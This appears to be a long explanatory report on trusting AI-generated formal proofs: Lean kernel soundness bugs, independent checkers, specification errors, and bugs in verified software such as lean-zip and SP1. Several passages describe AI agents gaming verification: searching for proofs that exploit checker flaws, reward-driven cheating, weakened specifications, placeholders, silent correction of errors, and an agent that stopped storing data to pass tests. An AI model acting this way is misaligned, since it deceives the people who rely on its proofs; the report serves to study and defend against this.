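Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one invalid proof in 100. If their errors are independent, both will accept one invalid proof in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100). A third such checker would reduce this to one in a million.

The second factor is the share of the first checker's errors that the second one repeats, so it is larger if the errors are related. If the second checker repeats half of them, both accept 1/100 × 1/2, or one invalid proof in 200. If it is an exact copy, the rate is one in 100, the same as with one checker.

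Lean's checkers share errors. lean4lean had the flaw behind the false Collatz disproof because its handling of data types was ported from the official kernel. Although nanoda is a separate program written in a different language, it also accepted one of the false proofs from August. Checkers that share a runtime or arithmetic library can also inherit its faults.

Even checkers with nothing in common give less protection when an AI agent searches for a proof they will accept. The one-in-10,000 figure is the chance that both accept a single invalid proof produced without regard to their flaws, but an agent usually keeps trying until something passes. If it makes 10,000 invalid attempts, each with an independent one-in-10,000 chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. A search that learns from the checkers' responses may need far fewer attempts.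 Kumar's proof shows that a single proof can be built to exploit unrelated flaws in both checkers.

Training can have the same effect as a search. Developers reward a language model for each proof the checker accepts, so a false proof that gets through earns the same reward as a valid one. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026) describes a $256 bet between two specialists, Max and Thomas, on what this will lead to. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated proof that passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it, and the flaw takes at least 48 hours to find.

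Max expects this because training of this kind has repeatedly produced models that cheat. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its systems were asked to look for all the Lean flaws they found, or came across some while trying to earn rewards. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean tools professionally, also expects some AI to cheat, but thinks the community would notice quickly. The exported file can't run code, so investigators can safely take it apart and examine it in many ways, and the tricks needed to disguise a false proof tend to stand out. He worries most about a small exploit buried in a very large proof, since language models can easily produce 100 million lines.

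So far, this kind of cheating seems to be more a future risk than a current problem. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean's checkers, wrote on December 3 in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that he had not yet seen an agent exploit bugs in Lean unless explicitly asked to. He dismisses the apparent exceptions as publicity stunts. Max writes that Kumar used the false Collatz proof to help launch a company, and that reviewers, including Claude, could see the cheating in it.

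### More kernels or a smaller one

Lean's developers argued in June that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would reveal alone. After the Collatz case, de Moura still defended using independent kernels, because the false proof had needed two distinct flaws and an out-of-date copy of nanoda.

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, disagrees. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (July 30, 2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He thinks it is better to put less in the kernel in the first place. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated data types, and Rocq's has them for recursive functions, and both have led to flaws. Isabelle and HOL Light start from a few axioms and derive these features as theorems. This is hard work for the developers, but a mistake in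 a derivation can't create a contradiction. Paulson admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though fewer than some other systems.

The evidence since then partly answers his first point. nanoda rejected the exploits for all the soundness flaws that Selsam reported in July, and both exploits for one of the August flaws. But these were deliberate tests, and none showed a second checker protecting someone who was relying on a false theorem. The two approaches are also compatible, since Lean's developers are simplifying their kernel's rules while adding new kernels.

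By October, users could run `lake check --paranoid` to recheck a project with the official kernel and four others. The command also runs the official kernel with extra protection that turns memory corruption into a visible crash. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the most unusual of the four other kernels, con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. Claude proved that whatever con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory in which it is true, so con-leche can never accept a proof of False. It checks Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library of 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

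One of the programs meant to remove the need to trust AI was itself written by an AI. The reason to trust it is again a checked proof, which the official Lean kernel accepted. A flaw in that kernel could in principle undermine the result, but only if Claude's proof used it. The proof also assumes that set theory is consistent. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites an older result that translates a logic of Lean's type into standard set theory with some additional axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in that set theory would also cast doubt on much of mathematics.

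con-leche's theorem is about its source code, which the Lean compiler still has to translate and the runtime has to execute. To cover this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the result, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler or runtime bug that affects one version is unlikely to affect the other in the same way. This is a stronger reason to expect independent errors than a difference in programming language alone, because each version also has a proof that its algorithm is right.

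These tools check only Lean proofs. They could check the Lean version of xv6 and the proofs about libsignal, but not the original xv6 proof or the 239 library theorems, which are in Rocq. Project size is another obstacle. De Moura writes that the current way of exporting proofs to other kernels doesn't scale to the largest Lean projects. One already has more than 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of more than a billion.

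### Questions to ask about an AI's proof

None of these accounts of the 2026 flaws describes a proof about real software that depended on one of them. Agents that cheated on software proofs have used easier methods, such as placeholders and weakened specifications. Comparing the agent's file with the original reveals those methods, but the kernel may not detect an exploit of its own flaws. The lack of known cases is reassuring about past proofs, but most of those proofs were written before language models could find such flaws.

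Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who runs the Xena Project blog, proposes four questions for anyone who receives Lean code from an AI. His examples in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) are mathematical, but the questions apply equally to software:

1. Does the formal statement say the same thing as the informal claim? No checker can answer this.
2. Does the code compile? When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for anything until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.
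3. Does the code prove that statement? An axiom audit and a clean recheck against a fixed challenge file answer this.
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel? Other kernels can test for this, subject to the limits on independence.

Buzzard wrote the tests after OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. He has no reason to think the proofs would fail, but for many of them nobody had yet done all the tests.

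Artificial Wasteland, a website written by instances of a language model, applied the same checks to the 26 Lean files behind its own claims. Two files no longer compiled under the newest release, and eight theorems in the others used an axiom that the site had said they didn't need. After repairs, every file passed all six kernel checks. A comparison of the files with the site's text found thirteen places where the site claimed more than the files proved.

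## Does the proved theorem say what its readers think it says?

Tolmach and Klaus describe two gaps that a proof checker can't detect. If the formal model doesn't match the code, the proof is about a slightly different program. A program can also satisfy the theorem and still do the wrong thing if the specification doesn't match the intent.

The earlier program with two workers and a lock could have either gap. Its formal model lets a worker test the lock and take it in a single step. If the real code needs two steps, both workers can find the lock free and enter the protected section together, even though the proof that this never happens is valid for the model. Or suppose the model is accurate, but the programmers wanted the lock to protect a file, and one worker also writes to that file from outside the protected section. The workers can then corrupt the file even though they are never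 both inside the section.

Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue shared by several threads. Before proving it correct, somebody has to decide whether "correct" means only that the queue never misuses memory, or also that items leave in the order they arrived. Somebody also has to decide whether the computer can run out of memory and which operations happen in a single step.

### Weak, over-strict and vacuous specifications

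A function's precondition limits the inputs it must handle, and its postcondition limits the outputs it may return. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses a function that searches a sorted list for a number k to illustrate what can go wrong. The function should return the leftmost position of k, counting from 0, or −1 if k isn't there. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the right answer for 20 is 1.

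| Mistake | Example | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak postcondition: any position of k will do. | It accepts 3 as the answer for 20. | A wrong program can pass. |
| Over-strict postcondition: the answer must be a position of k. | It rejects −1 as the answer for 24. | A correct program fails. |
| Weak precondition: the list may be in any order. | It accepts the list 3, 2, 3. | A program that relies on the order fails. |
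| Over-strict precondition: each number must be greater than the one before. | It rejects the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. | A program that mishandles repeated numbers can pass. |

If a postcondition is too strict or a precondition is too weak, the program has to do too much, so the proof fails and somebody investigates. A weak postcondition or an overly strict precondition makes the proof easier, and nobody gets a warning.

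*Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a case where a language model made both of the mistakes that give no warning. A Java method was supposed to swap the case of a letter and leave other characters unchanged. The model wrote a precondition that excluded valid characters such as "+", and a postcondition that required only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter. The verifier accepted the method, but it could also have accepted one that turns every character into "A".

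A vacuous specification is the extreme case. As *VerusEval* (2026) explains, any program meets a specification whose precondition is never true or whose postcondition is always true. For the search function, the precondition could require a sorted list whose first number is greater than its last. No list qualifies, so a function that always returns 7 would pass. (The xv6 crash-safety theorem was vacuous in a less obvious way, because its formal model restored the disk at every start.)

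Hardware engineers found long ago that a verified formula can hold trivially. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) cites a report by Beer and colleagues that about 20% of formulas at IBM typically held trivially in the first verification runs. Language models seem to write weak specifications more often than trivial ones. *Re:Form* (2025) sorted 115 failures of language models trained on Dafny and found 60 weak specifications and four trivial ones. Weak specifications are also harder to detect, because they rule out some wrong programs.

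### A virtual machine announced as verified

SP1 Hypercube is a virtual machine, a program that imitates a processor. It runs RISC-V programs and produces a cryptographic certificate that each run was correct, so others can check the certificate instead of repeating the run. In October 2025, its developer, Succinct Labs, announced that it and the security company Nethermind had verified SP1's core in Lean, covering 62 instructions. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, an article on an Ethereum Foundation website, Gunton (2026) counts 51 instructions with complete and correct proofs.

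SP1 records each instruction it executes as a row of numbers, and a certificate can contain only rows that satisfy equations called constraints. The Lean theorem for an instruction assumes that a row satisfies the constraints and matches the processor's state before the instruction. It concludes that SP1's next state is the one required by the official Sail description of RISC-V, which the xv6 proof also uses.

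The JALR instruction jumps to a computed address. The RISC-V standard requires the processor to add a constant to the number in a register, then set the last binary digit of the sum to 0. SP1 omitted the last step and also required the resulting address to be a multiple of 4.

| Sum | Address under the standard | What SP1 did | Does the theorem apply? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1000 | 1000 | jumped to 1000 | yes |
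| 1001 | 1000 | rejected 1001, so it could not produce a certificate | no |

The theorem doesn't apply to 1001 because of this assumption:

```
(h_valid_pc : (Main[15].val + Main[21].val) % 4 = 0)
```

The two entries of `Main` hold the lowest parts of the numbers that SP1 adds, so the assumption is that their sum is a multiple of 4. Every multiple of 4 already ends in a binary 0, so setting that digit to 0 changes nothing. The assumption therefore excludes every sum that the omitted step would change.

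According to a comment in the Lean file, a newer version of SP1 would make it possible to prove the assumption from the constraints. Proving it would have removed the assumption but not the bug. The theorems are about soundness, the property that SP1 never certifies a wrong step, and rejecting 1001 does not violate it. The bug violates completeness, the property that SP1 can certify every correct step. Nobody could have used the bug to certify a false result, but an attacker might have used it to make the service fail. The project had set out to prove only soundness, although the word used in the announcement was "correctness".

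Ordinary testing exposed the omission. The RISC-V community maintains certification tests, small programs that include the results expected under the Sail description. SP1 passed 62 of the 64 tests for its instruction set. It failed one because its developers had never implemented the FENCE instruction, and the other because of JALR. Compilers almost never produce a jump like the one to 1001, so the practical effect may have been small. Succinct fixed the bug in its next release.

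Alex Hicks then had a language-model agent list every theorem in the project with its assumptions, and judge them against the RISC-V standard. The agent found that a theorem about SLTI, an instruction that compares a number with a constant, was vacuous because one assumption required `Main[31]` to be 0 and another required it to be 1. The first assumption was a copy-and-paste error in a declaration 50 lines earlier, and Lean had added it to the theorem automatically. SP1 had implemented SLTI correctly, and the intended theorem was easy to prove once the error was fixed.

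The agent also found that the theorems about loading two or four bytes compared SP1 with the official description of loading one byte. Gunton's list of the 11 instructions without a complete and correct proof is as follows:

| Instructions | Problem |
| --- | --- |
| SLTI | The theorem is vacuous. |
| JALR | An assumption excludes valid inputs. |
| LUI, AUIPC, LD | There is no theorem. |
| LB, LBU | The proof is unfinished. |
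| LH, LHU, LW, LWU | The proof is unfinished, and the theorem describes a one-byte load. |

Even the other 51 theorems cover only one step each. Combining them into a theorem about a whole run would depend on parts of SP1 that the announcement listed as unverified.

Human experts appear to have written these vacuous and misdirected theorems without help from AI. Gunton credits the proofs to Nethermind and Succinct and mentions a language model only in the later audit, where it found errors that people had missed.

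### How faithfully language models write specifications

Agarwal and colleagues' main test used 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. Language models had to write the Verus specification for each problem but not the program. A Verus specification is a logical statement that a computer can't normally run, so the researchers extended Verus to compile it into ordinary code. They then checked whether each specification accepted valid inputs and correct outputs and rejected the rest. Many of the test cases came from contestants, who had devised them to break one another's programs.

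Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because much of what they wrote didn't compile. Each attempt had a budget of $2.50, so these scores aren't upper limits on what the models can do. A specification that passes every test can still be wrong, because the tests may not cover the error.

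GPT-5.3-Codex often wrote a wrong specification for a problem it could solve. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that it had specified wrongly and found that it could write a correct Python program for 153 of them. Many of its specifications were too weak. Its score would have been about 77% instead of 58% if the tests had checked only that a specification accepts what it should. It was also unreliable at checking its own specifications. When shown 191 that had failed a test, it approved 49.

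*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured the same problem in mathematics. An agent based on GPT-5.2 translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Of the 227 translations, 87.2% compiled, but two language-model judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. (Tolmach and Klaus quote 89.5% and 60.5%, from an earlier version of the paper.) People reviewed all 67 translations that compiled but that the judges rejected, and confirmed that 54 were wrong.

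A language model that keeps revising a statement until it compiles may change the statement's meaning. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. When it could read the compiler's error messages and try again, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. The number of faithful translations nearly tripled, but the number that compiled and failed the judges rose from 9 to 76.

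Newer language models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had one attempt at each statement and no tools. GPT-5.2, the judge, accepted 83% of the translations from each model. A further review attributed only 4 of the 54 rejections to translation errors, and most of the others to mistakes by the judge. Nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Still, faithful translation of short textbook statements no longer seems a serious obstacle. Software specifications are often much longer, and the people who write them have no textbook to supply the exact wording.

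These results also show how a fixed judge becomes less useful as language models improve. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the translations are unfaithful, 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 1% are unfaithful, the figure falls to 8%, so a person who checks the rejections will mostly find faithful translations.

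### Mistakes that disappear in translation

Textbook statements are nearly all true, but the important case in verification is a program or argument that is wrong. A translator may repair the error without mentioning it, which Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call silent correction in *FaithformBench*. They took 12,784 steps from correct mathematical solutions and had a language model introduce an error into each. Eight language models translated both versions into Lean, and a separate program tried to prove or refute each translation. If a wrong step became a provable theorem, the translation had to be unfaithful.

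One altered step claimed that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3^(x+2) is 9 times 3^x. Kimina, a language model trained specifically for such translations, declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the translated theorem is vacuously true even though the original claim is false. When Kimina translated the correct version, with 45, it declared x to be a real number.

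All four specially trained models often made silent corrections. Goedel, which was best at translating correct steps, was also the most likely to turn wrong steps into provable theorems. Cornish and colleagues suggest this is a side effect of training models to produce correct Lean proofs. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, made silent corrections much less often.

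*LeanSide* (2026), about a system that checks students' proofs, found the same pattern. Experts judged the system's translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes don't match. Lean wouldn't compile a faithful translation, so the system corrected the slip to get the translation to compile, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning.

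A language model that turns code into a formal model could make the same kind of correction, and the proof would then succeed for a program without the bug. The language model can also change the specification after finding a bug. The newsletter Computer Things describes an agent that checked TLA+ designs and, when it found a race between processes, often proposed changing the specification to allow races.

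### Formal models of the textbook instead of the code

*SysMoBench* (2025) tests how well language models describe existing code. The model must read a system's source code and write a TLA+ description of how the implementation behaves, along with the properties it should satisfy. The systems range from a simple operating-system lock to etcd and ZooKeeper.

*Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, a SIGOPS article for operating systems researchers, describes what prompted the benchmark. Its creators had asked Claude for a formal model of etcd's version of Raft. The result compiled and ran in the model checker TLC, but it was essentially the formal model from the appendix of the Raft paper and had little to do with etcd.

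To detect this, the benchmark compares each formal model with recorded runs of the real system. It splits each recording into steps, each with a state before, an action and a state after. TLC then checks whether the same action in the formal model can lead from the first state to the second. In 2026, leading language models scored close to 100% on syntax, but averaged about 46% on this comparison and 41% on the safety and liveness properties, where individual language models' scores ranged from 16% to 81%.

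Claude Sonnet's formal model of ZooKeeper's leader election had two typical errors. In the real code, a server keeps one vote from each of the other servers and replaces it when a new one arrives, but the model kept both votes, as textbook examples often do. When a server receives a message from a later election round, the real code updates the server's round number and then processes the message. The model rejected such messages, so it could never reach states that the real system enters in every election.

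A safety proof about a formal model covers only the real behaviour that the model allows, so it misses any bug in behaviour the model leaves out. If the model allows everything the real system does and some extra behaviour, the proof still covers the real system, though the extra states may make the proof harder or produce false alarms. Refusing messages leaves out real behaviour, and so does keeping old votes, because after a server changes its vote, the formal model has no state with only the new one.

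The low averages are for language models working without an agent's tools. Specula, an agent that the same team built for this task, got full marks on the comparison and the properties. *Specula* (2026) reports that the agent found 249 bugs in real systems and that the team reproduced all of them in the code, so these findings don't depend on the formal models being accurate.

### Ways to test a specification

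The most direct way to test a specification is to try it on examples. Faria and colleagues did this with the Dafny programs described earlier and found that ordinary test suites reliably exposed wrong specifications that the verifier had accepted. Four programs still had a precondition that was too weak or a postcondition that was too strong. After the researchers added examples that the specification should reject, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four.

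An author can rule out vacuity by proving that at least one example satisfies all of a theorem's conditions. This check would have exposed the SLTI theorem, because no number is both 0 and 1, but not the JALR assumption, which the sum 1000 satisfies. So reviewers also need to try unusual inputs that the documentation allows, such as 1001.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes an automatic check for vacuity. A program replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless statement and runs the same proof again. If the proof still works, it never used the conclusion, and the theorem's conditions probably contradict each other. The researchers added this check after finding that a theorem with contradictory conditions had passed an earlier test because its translation back into ordinary language looked faithful. The check can miss a contradiction that the proof doesn't use.

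One way to test whether a specification is too weak is to break the program deliberately and try to verify it again. If the search function now returns the rightmost position of k and still passes, the postcondition is too weak. A failed proof is less informative, because the change may only have broken the old invariants. The test also covers only bugs that somebody thought to introduce.

A similar method changes the specification instead. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one agent writes eligibility rules as a Dafny specification and another writes the program. The researchers alter individual conditions and flag any specification that doesn't distinguish the altered versions. They also look for programs that simply call the specification to get the answer, which always pass even if the specification is wrong.

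Recorded runs test whether the formal model matches the code, but only for the behaviour they contain. In one SysMoBench test, the recordings never included a certain way of taking a lock, so that part of the formal model went untested. Recordings also simplify the state, and may include, for example, a log's length and the term of its last entry but not the entries in the middle.

Mechanical translation gives stronger assurance. Tolmach and Klaus recommend a translator that follows a formal definition of the programming language. Its developers can prove that it translates each construct correctly, then extend the result to whole programs by induction on program structure. Fixing a mistake in a translation rule corrects it for every program, whereas a language model may make a different mistake each time. If such a proof takes too much work, the developers can run the program and an executable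 formal model on the same random inputs and compare the results.

SP1's developers mechanically translated both the constraints and the Sail description. The wrong load widths were in the short definitions that connected the two, where somebody had written 1 instead of 2 or 4.

Somebody therefore has to read the theorem and the definitions behind it, and experts can disagree about what they read. In the mathematics study, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of the translations in one sample. One disputed translation was of the statement that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Some matrices have no inverse, but Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of such a matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix then meets every condition and doesn't contain the identity, so the Lean statement is false. The three reviewers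 rated the translation's faithfulness 10, 5 and 2 on a scale of 0 to 10.

Gunton recommends proving a few theorems about the whole system instead of dozens about its parts, which leaves less to read and less room for errors where the parts connect. The published proofs should also identify the exact versions of the code and the standard. SP1's Lean project didn't record which version of SP1 its constraints came from. Gunton would also have an AI and someone new to the project review the claims before any public announcement.

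### Is specification now the bottleneck?

Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, choosing the specification, the formal model and the assumptions becomes the main difficulty. Their company sells verification services, including this kind of work, but independent evidence supports their view. Agents wrote the proofs for xv6 and for Swamy's library of algorithms, while people spent much of their time deciding what to prove or finding out that a specification was too weak. But the proofs themselves are sometimes still the main difficulty. On TLAPS-Bench, where people had written the formal models and properties, the best language model failed to prove more than half of the hardest properties.

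One reply is that some useful properties need hardly any specification. A program shouldn't crash or misuse memory, whatever its purpose. The 239 library theorems that Anthropic and Theorem generated use the same definition of a crash and the same formal models of the processor and operating system. Reviewing these once is far less work than reviewing 239 separate specifications, though a mistake in them would affect every theorem.

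This approach works because people agree on what a crash is. Many serious bugs instead break rules specific to one program. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the software's implicit rules, and notes that they rarely cause the kinds of failure automated tools detect. Somebody has to make these rules explicit before anyone can prove that a program follows them.

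For some software, a standard already sets out the rules. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to a published standard, and the Sail description serves as such a standard for RISC-V processors. With a standard, people don't have to invent a specification, but they still have to connect the theorem to the standard correctly, which SP1's developers failed to do for some load instructions.

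## What can still fail in a program whose proof is correct?

A program can fail even if its theorem is the right one and the checker correctly accepted the proof. The program depends on other software and on hardware that the proof may not cover, and its users usually need more from it than the theorem guarantees. In April 2026, a demanding test exposed bugs just outside the verified code of a compression library that agents had written and proved in Lean.

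### A compression library with a proof

Early in 2026, Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, had Claude convert the C compression library zlib to Lean with little human guidance. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes the steps. Claude wrote a readable Lean version, lean-zip, and ran zlib's existing tests on it. It then stated and proved the library's key properties. The main theorem at the time amounted to this:

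```
if data is smaller than 1 GB:
    decompress(compress(data, level)) = data
```

The theorem holds for any data below the limit and for every compression level. The limit comes from Claude's proof, not from the zlib format. Claude needed to bound the "fuel", a counter that limits how many steps a function can take, and chose a bound that was large enough. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit.

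By itself, the theorem covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, not damaged files or files from other programs. It also doesn't show that the compressed data follows the zlib format, because two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy the theorem. To check the format, de Moura relies on zlib's tests, which lean-zip passed.

### 106 million test runs

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me), Kiran Gopinathan describes having Claude attack lean-zip over a weekend. Gopinathan first deleted the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on compression and five ways of unpacking files, using tools that detect memory errors. It also wrote 48 files that imitated known attacks on zlib. The 105,823,818 runs exposed two bugs.

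Claude found no memory errors in the library's own code. The round-trip theorem explains little of this, because most of the tests used damaged or hostile files, which the theorem doesn't cover. The protection comes mainly from the Lean language itself. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decoder for the newer Zstandard format that at one point reads the first byte of a block, which is safe only if the block isn't empty. In C, reading from an empty block is undefined behavior, and many modern languages check for it while the program runs. Lean also lets the programmer prove in advance that the block isn't empty, which takes only a very short proof in this case. A library in another memory-safe language might have done as well as lean-zip in Gopinathan's test, which had no comparison program.

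Both bugs involved the number in a ZIP archive's header that gives each file's compressed size. The archive parser in lean-zip requested that much memory without comparing the number with the size of the archive. A 156-byte archive could list a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and the program would then run out of memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the number first. Kirancodes.me at one point calls all the tested code verified, but later explains that there were never any theorems about the archive parser.

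If the archive claimed the largest possible 64-bit number, 2^64 − 1, the same request triggered a bug in Lean's runtime, the supporting C++ code that compiled Lean programs use. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, because it needs 24 for its own records. But 64-bit arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 2^64:

(2^64 − 1) + 24 = 2^64 + 23, which becomes 23

The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes and then tried to read up to 2^64 − 1 bytes into them, which could overwrite neighbouring memory. Every version of Lean 4 had this bug, and a five-line program could trigger it. According to the release notes for Lean (2026) version 4.29.1, dated April 14, the runtime now detects the overflow and reports that it is out of memory. The archive parser still needs its own check, because an out-of-memory error can also stop the program.

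Lean's proof kernel could not have caught the runtime bug, because in Lean's logic a byte array can have any finite length and there is always room for it. In an interview (Lorica, 2026, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*), de Moura says that to trust a result proved in Lean, you need to trust only the kernel. That is true of the theorem, but anyone who runs lean-zip also has to trust the compiler and the runtime. The xv6 proof avoids this particular gap because it is about the machine code.

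Proving that the parser extracts the right files from every valid archive would not have prevented the crash, because the archive that caused it is invalid. Also, if the formal model has unlimited memory, a request for exabytes succeeds. The specification would have to limit memory use, for example by requiring that the parser never request more bytes than the archive contains. This requirement is easy to state and would have prevented both failures.

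The original zlib provides a rough comparison. In February, 7ASecurity (2026) reported ten findings from an audit of the C library. Five were recommendations for hardening it, and the auditors called the code "robust and well-engineered". *zlib security audit by 7asecurity* (James, 2026) identifies the most serious finding as a buffer overflow in an old output function. The two tests used different methods, so comparing the number of findings wouldn't be fair. But zlib's overflow was in the library's own code, while lean-zip's was in the runtime.

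### Earlier bugs in verified software

Two older studies found a similar pattern in software that people had verified without language models. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool the researchers built to write random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled every program with several compilers and ran the results. A compiler whose version gave a different answer from the others probably had a bug. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

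Yang and colleagues tested CompCert, a verified compiler, along with other compilers. They found six bugs in its unverified front end, the part that first interprets the C code. One made a function return 0 instead of 1 because the compiler treated −1 as a huge positive number. Two more bugs came from a gap in the formal model of the PowerPC processor. An instruction had 16 bits for a signed number, which must be between −32,768 and 32,767, but CompCert generated code that used −44,432. The model left out this limit because CompCert's developers expected the assembler to enforce it, and the assembler did. In the middle of the compiler, where the other compilers had many bugs, Yang and colleagues found none in CompCert after about six years of processor time.

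*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in which several servers keep copies of the same data. The researchers found the bugs by reading the code and testing it with faulty networks and disks.

| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
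| CompCert: unverified front end | 6 | The compiler treated −1 as a positive number. |
| CompCert: formal model of the processor | 2 | The model left out the limit on a number inside an instruction. |
| Distributed systems: code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old saved data before it had safely written the new copy, so a crash in between lost data. |
| Distributed systems: verification tools | 3 | If a signal arrived during the check, IronFleet's tool could accept an incorrect program. |
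| Distributed systems: specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't require each request to take effect exactly once. |

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no mistakes in how the verified systems implemented their protocols. That result is impressive because many of the known bugs they examined in mature unverified systems were protocol bugs. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no bugs in its connecting code.

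One of the 11 bugs in the connecting code showed up in a function that Verdi's tools had generated from verified code. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function called itself so many times that it ran out of stack memory and crashed. The proof covered what the function returns, but not how much memory it needs. Lean-zip's archive parser failed for a similar reason.

The specification bug in IronFleet led to a disagreement. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines so that the servers no longer filtered out repeated requests, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about this and had not meant the property they proved to include it, and they added a comment to the code saying so. The original program did filter out repeats, so its users were safe, but the proof would not have protected them from a later change that removed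 the filter.

Three prototypes are a small sample, but both studies suggest that testers should concentrate on the places where verified code meets everything else. In the distributed systems, these places usually amounted to a few hundred lines of code. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for them that detected 13 of the 16 bugs. John Regehr, who worked on the compiler study and later tested CompCert again, writes that confidence in CompCert requires either closely checking the formal models of C and the processor or using another method, such as comparing it with other compilers.

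### What a theorem about reachable states leaves out

Even if the proof covers all the code, a program can still fail without entering a state that the specification forbids. A larger formal model or a different theorem can rule out some of these failures.

A server that never answers violates no ordinary safety property. Nine of the 11 bugs in connecting code made servers crash or hang. In Chapar, a single lost packet could prevent a server's clients from ever seeing an update, because the code relied on a network that never loses packets. Proofs of progress can exclude such failures, and IronFleet set out to prove progress as well as safety. But these proofs must assume something about the network, for example that a message eventually arrives if the sender keeps repeating it, because no program can make progress if nothing ever gets through.

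The time a program takes to run can reveal a secret. De Moura imagines an AI that rewrites a library for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and adds a branch that depends on the secret key. The output is still correct, so the library passes its tests, but an attacker can learn something about the key by timing it. To rule this out, the formal model can record every branch the program takes and every memory address it uses. The proof must then show that two runs that differ only in the key produce the same record. Even then, a processor that multiplies some numbers faster than others could leak the key, because the Sail description of RISC-V defines what each instruction does but not how long it takes.

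A formal model can include hardware faults if its designers know what kind to expect. The xv6 proof covers power failures at any moment, and another proof could show that a program recovers from memory faults that flip one bit at a time. No proof can allow for every fault, because a processor that might do anything could enter any state. Engineers therefore have to measure how often the remaining faults occur and reduce them by other means, such as spare processors.

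The same source code can behave differently on another processor or with another compiler setting. Runtime Verification found an example while rewriting C code from an operating system kernel in Rust. The code calculates the size of an image buffer by multiplying the width, the height and the number of bits per pixel, then dividing by 8. It uses 32-bit numbers, so the product can wrap around. For an image of 16,384 by 8,192 pixels with 32 bits each, the product is 2^32, which wraps to 0. The kernel is compiled with a setting that makes the compiler allow for wrapping. The company's test program was compiled without that setting, so the compiler optimised the code differently and its behaviour no longer matched the Rust version. This mismatch led the company to the defect.

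As with the library proofs, a proof about one build doesn't automatically apply to another. Engineers can repeat the proof for each build, prove the source code correct instead (as Category Labs does), or use a formal model that allows everything a family of processors might do. Each option covers only processors and settings that somebody has described.

A formal model cannot cover future changes to the code, but a project can require a new proof before it accepts each change. Agents make this much easier. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, reports that agents repeatedly optimised lean-zip while Lean rechecked the proof after every change. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust library, although other libraries were faster and lean-zip used more memory. ImperialViolet suggests that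 language models may make it less important to structure proofs so that people can easily repair them. The models took about 20 minutes to prove four properties of a table in the Zstandard decoder, though they had to change the code that builds the table. ImperialViolet also warns that very precise types can spread the effects of a change through a program, and that the work might grow too quickly in large systems.

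Rechecking protects only the properties in the specification. Lorica describes an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The new version still passed every test, and it could also have been proved correct if the specification hadn't required the data to be stored.

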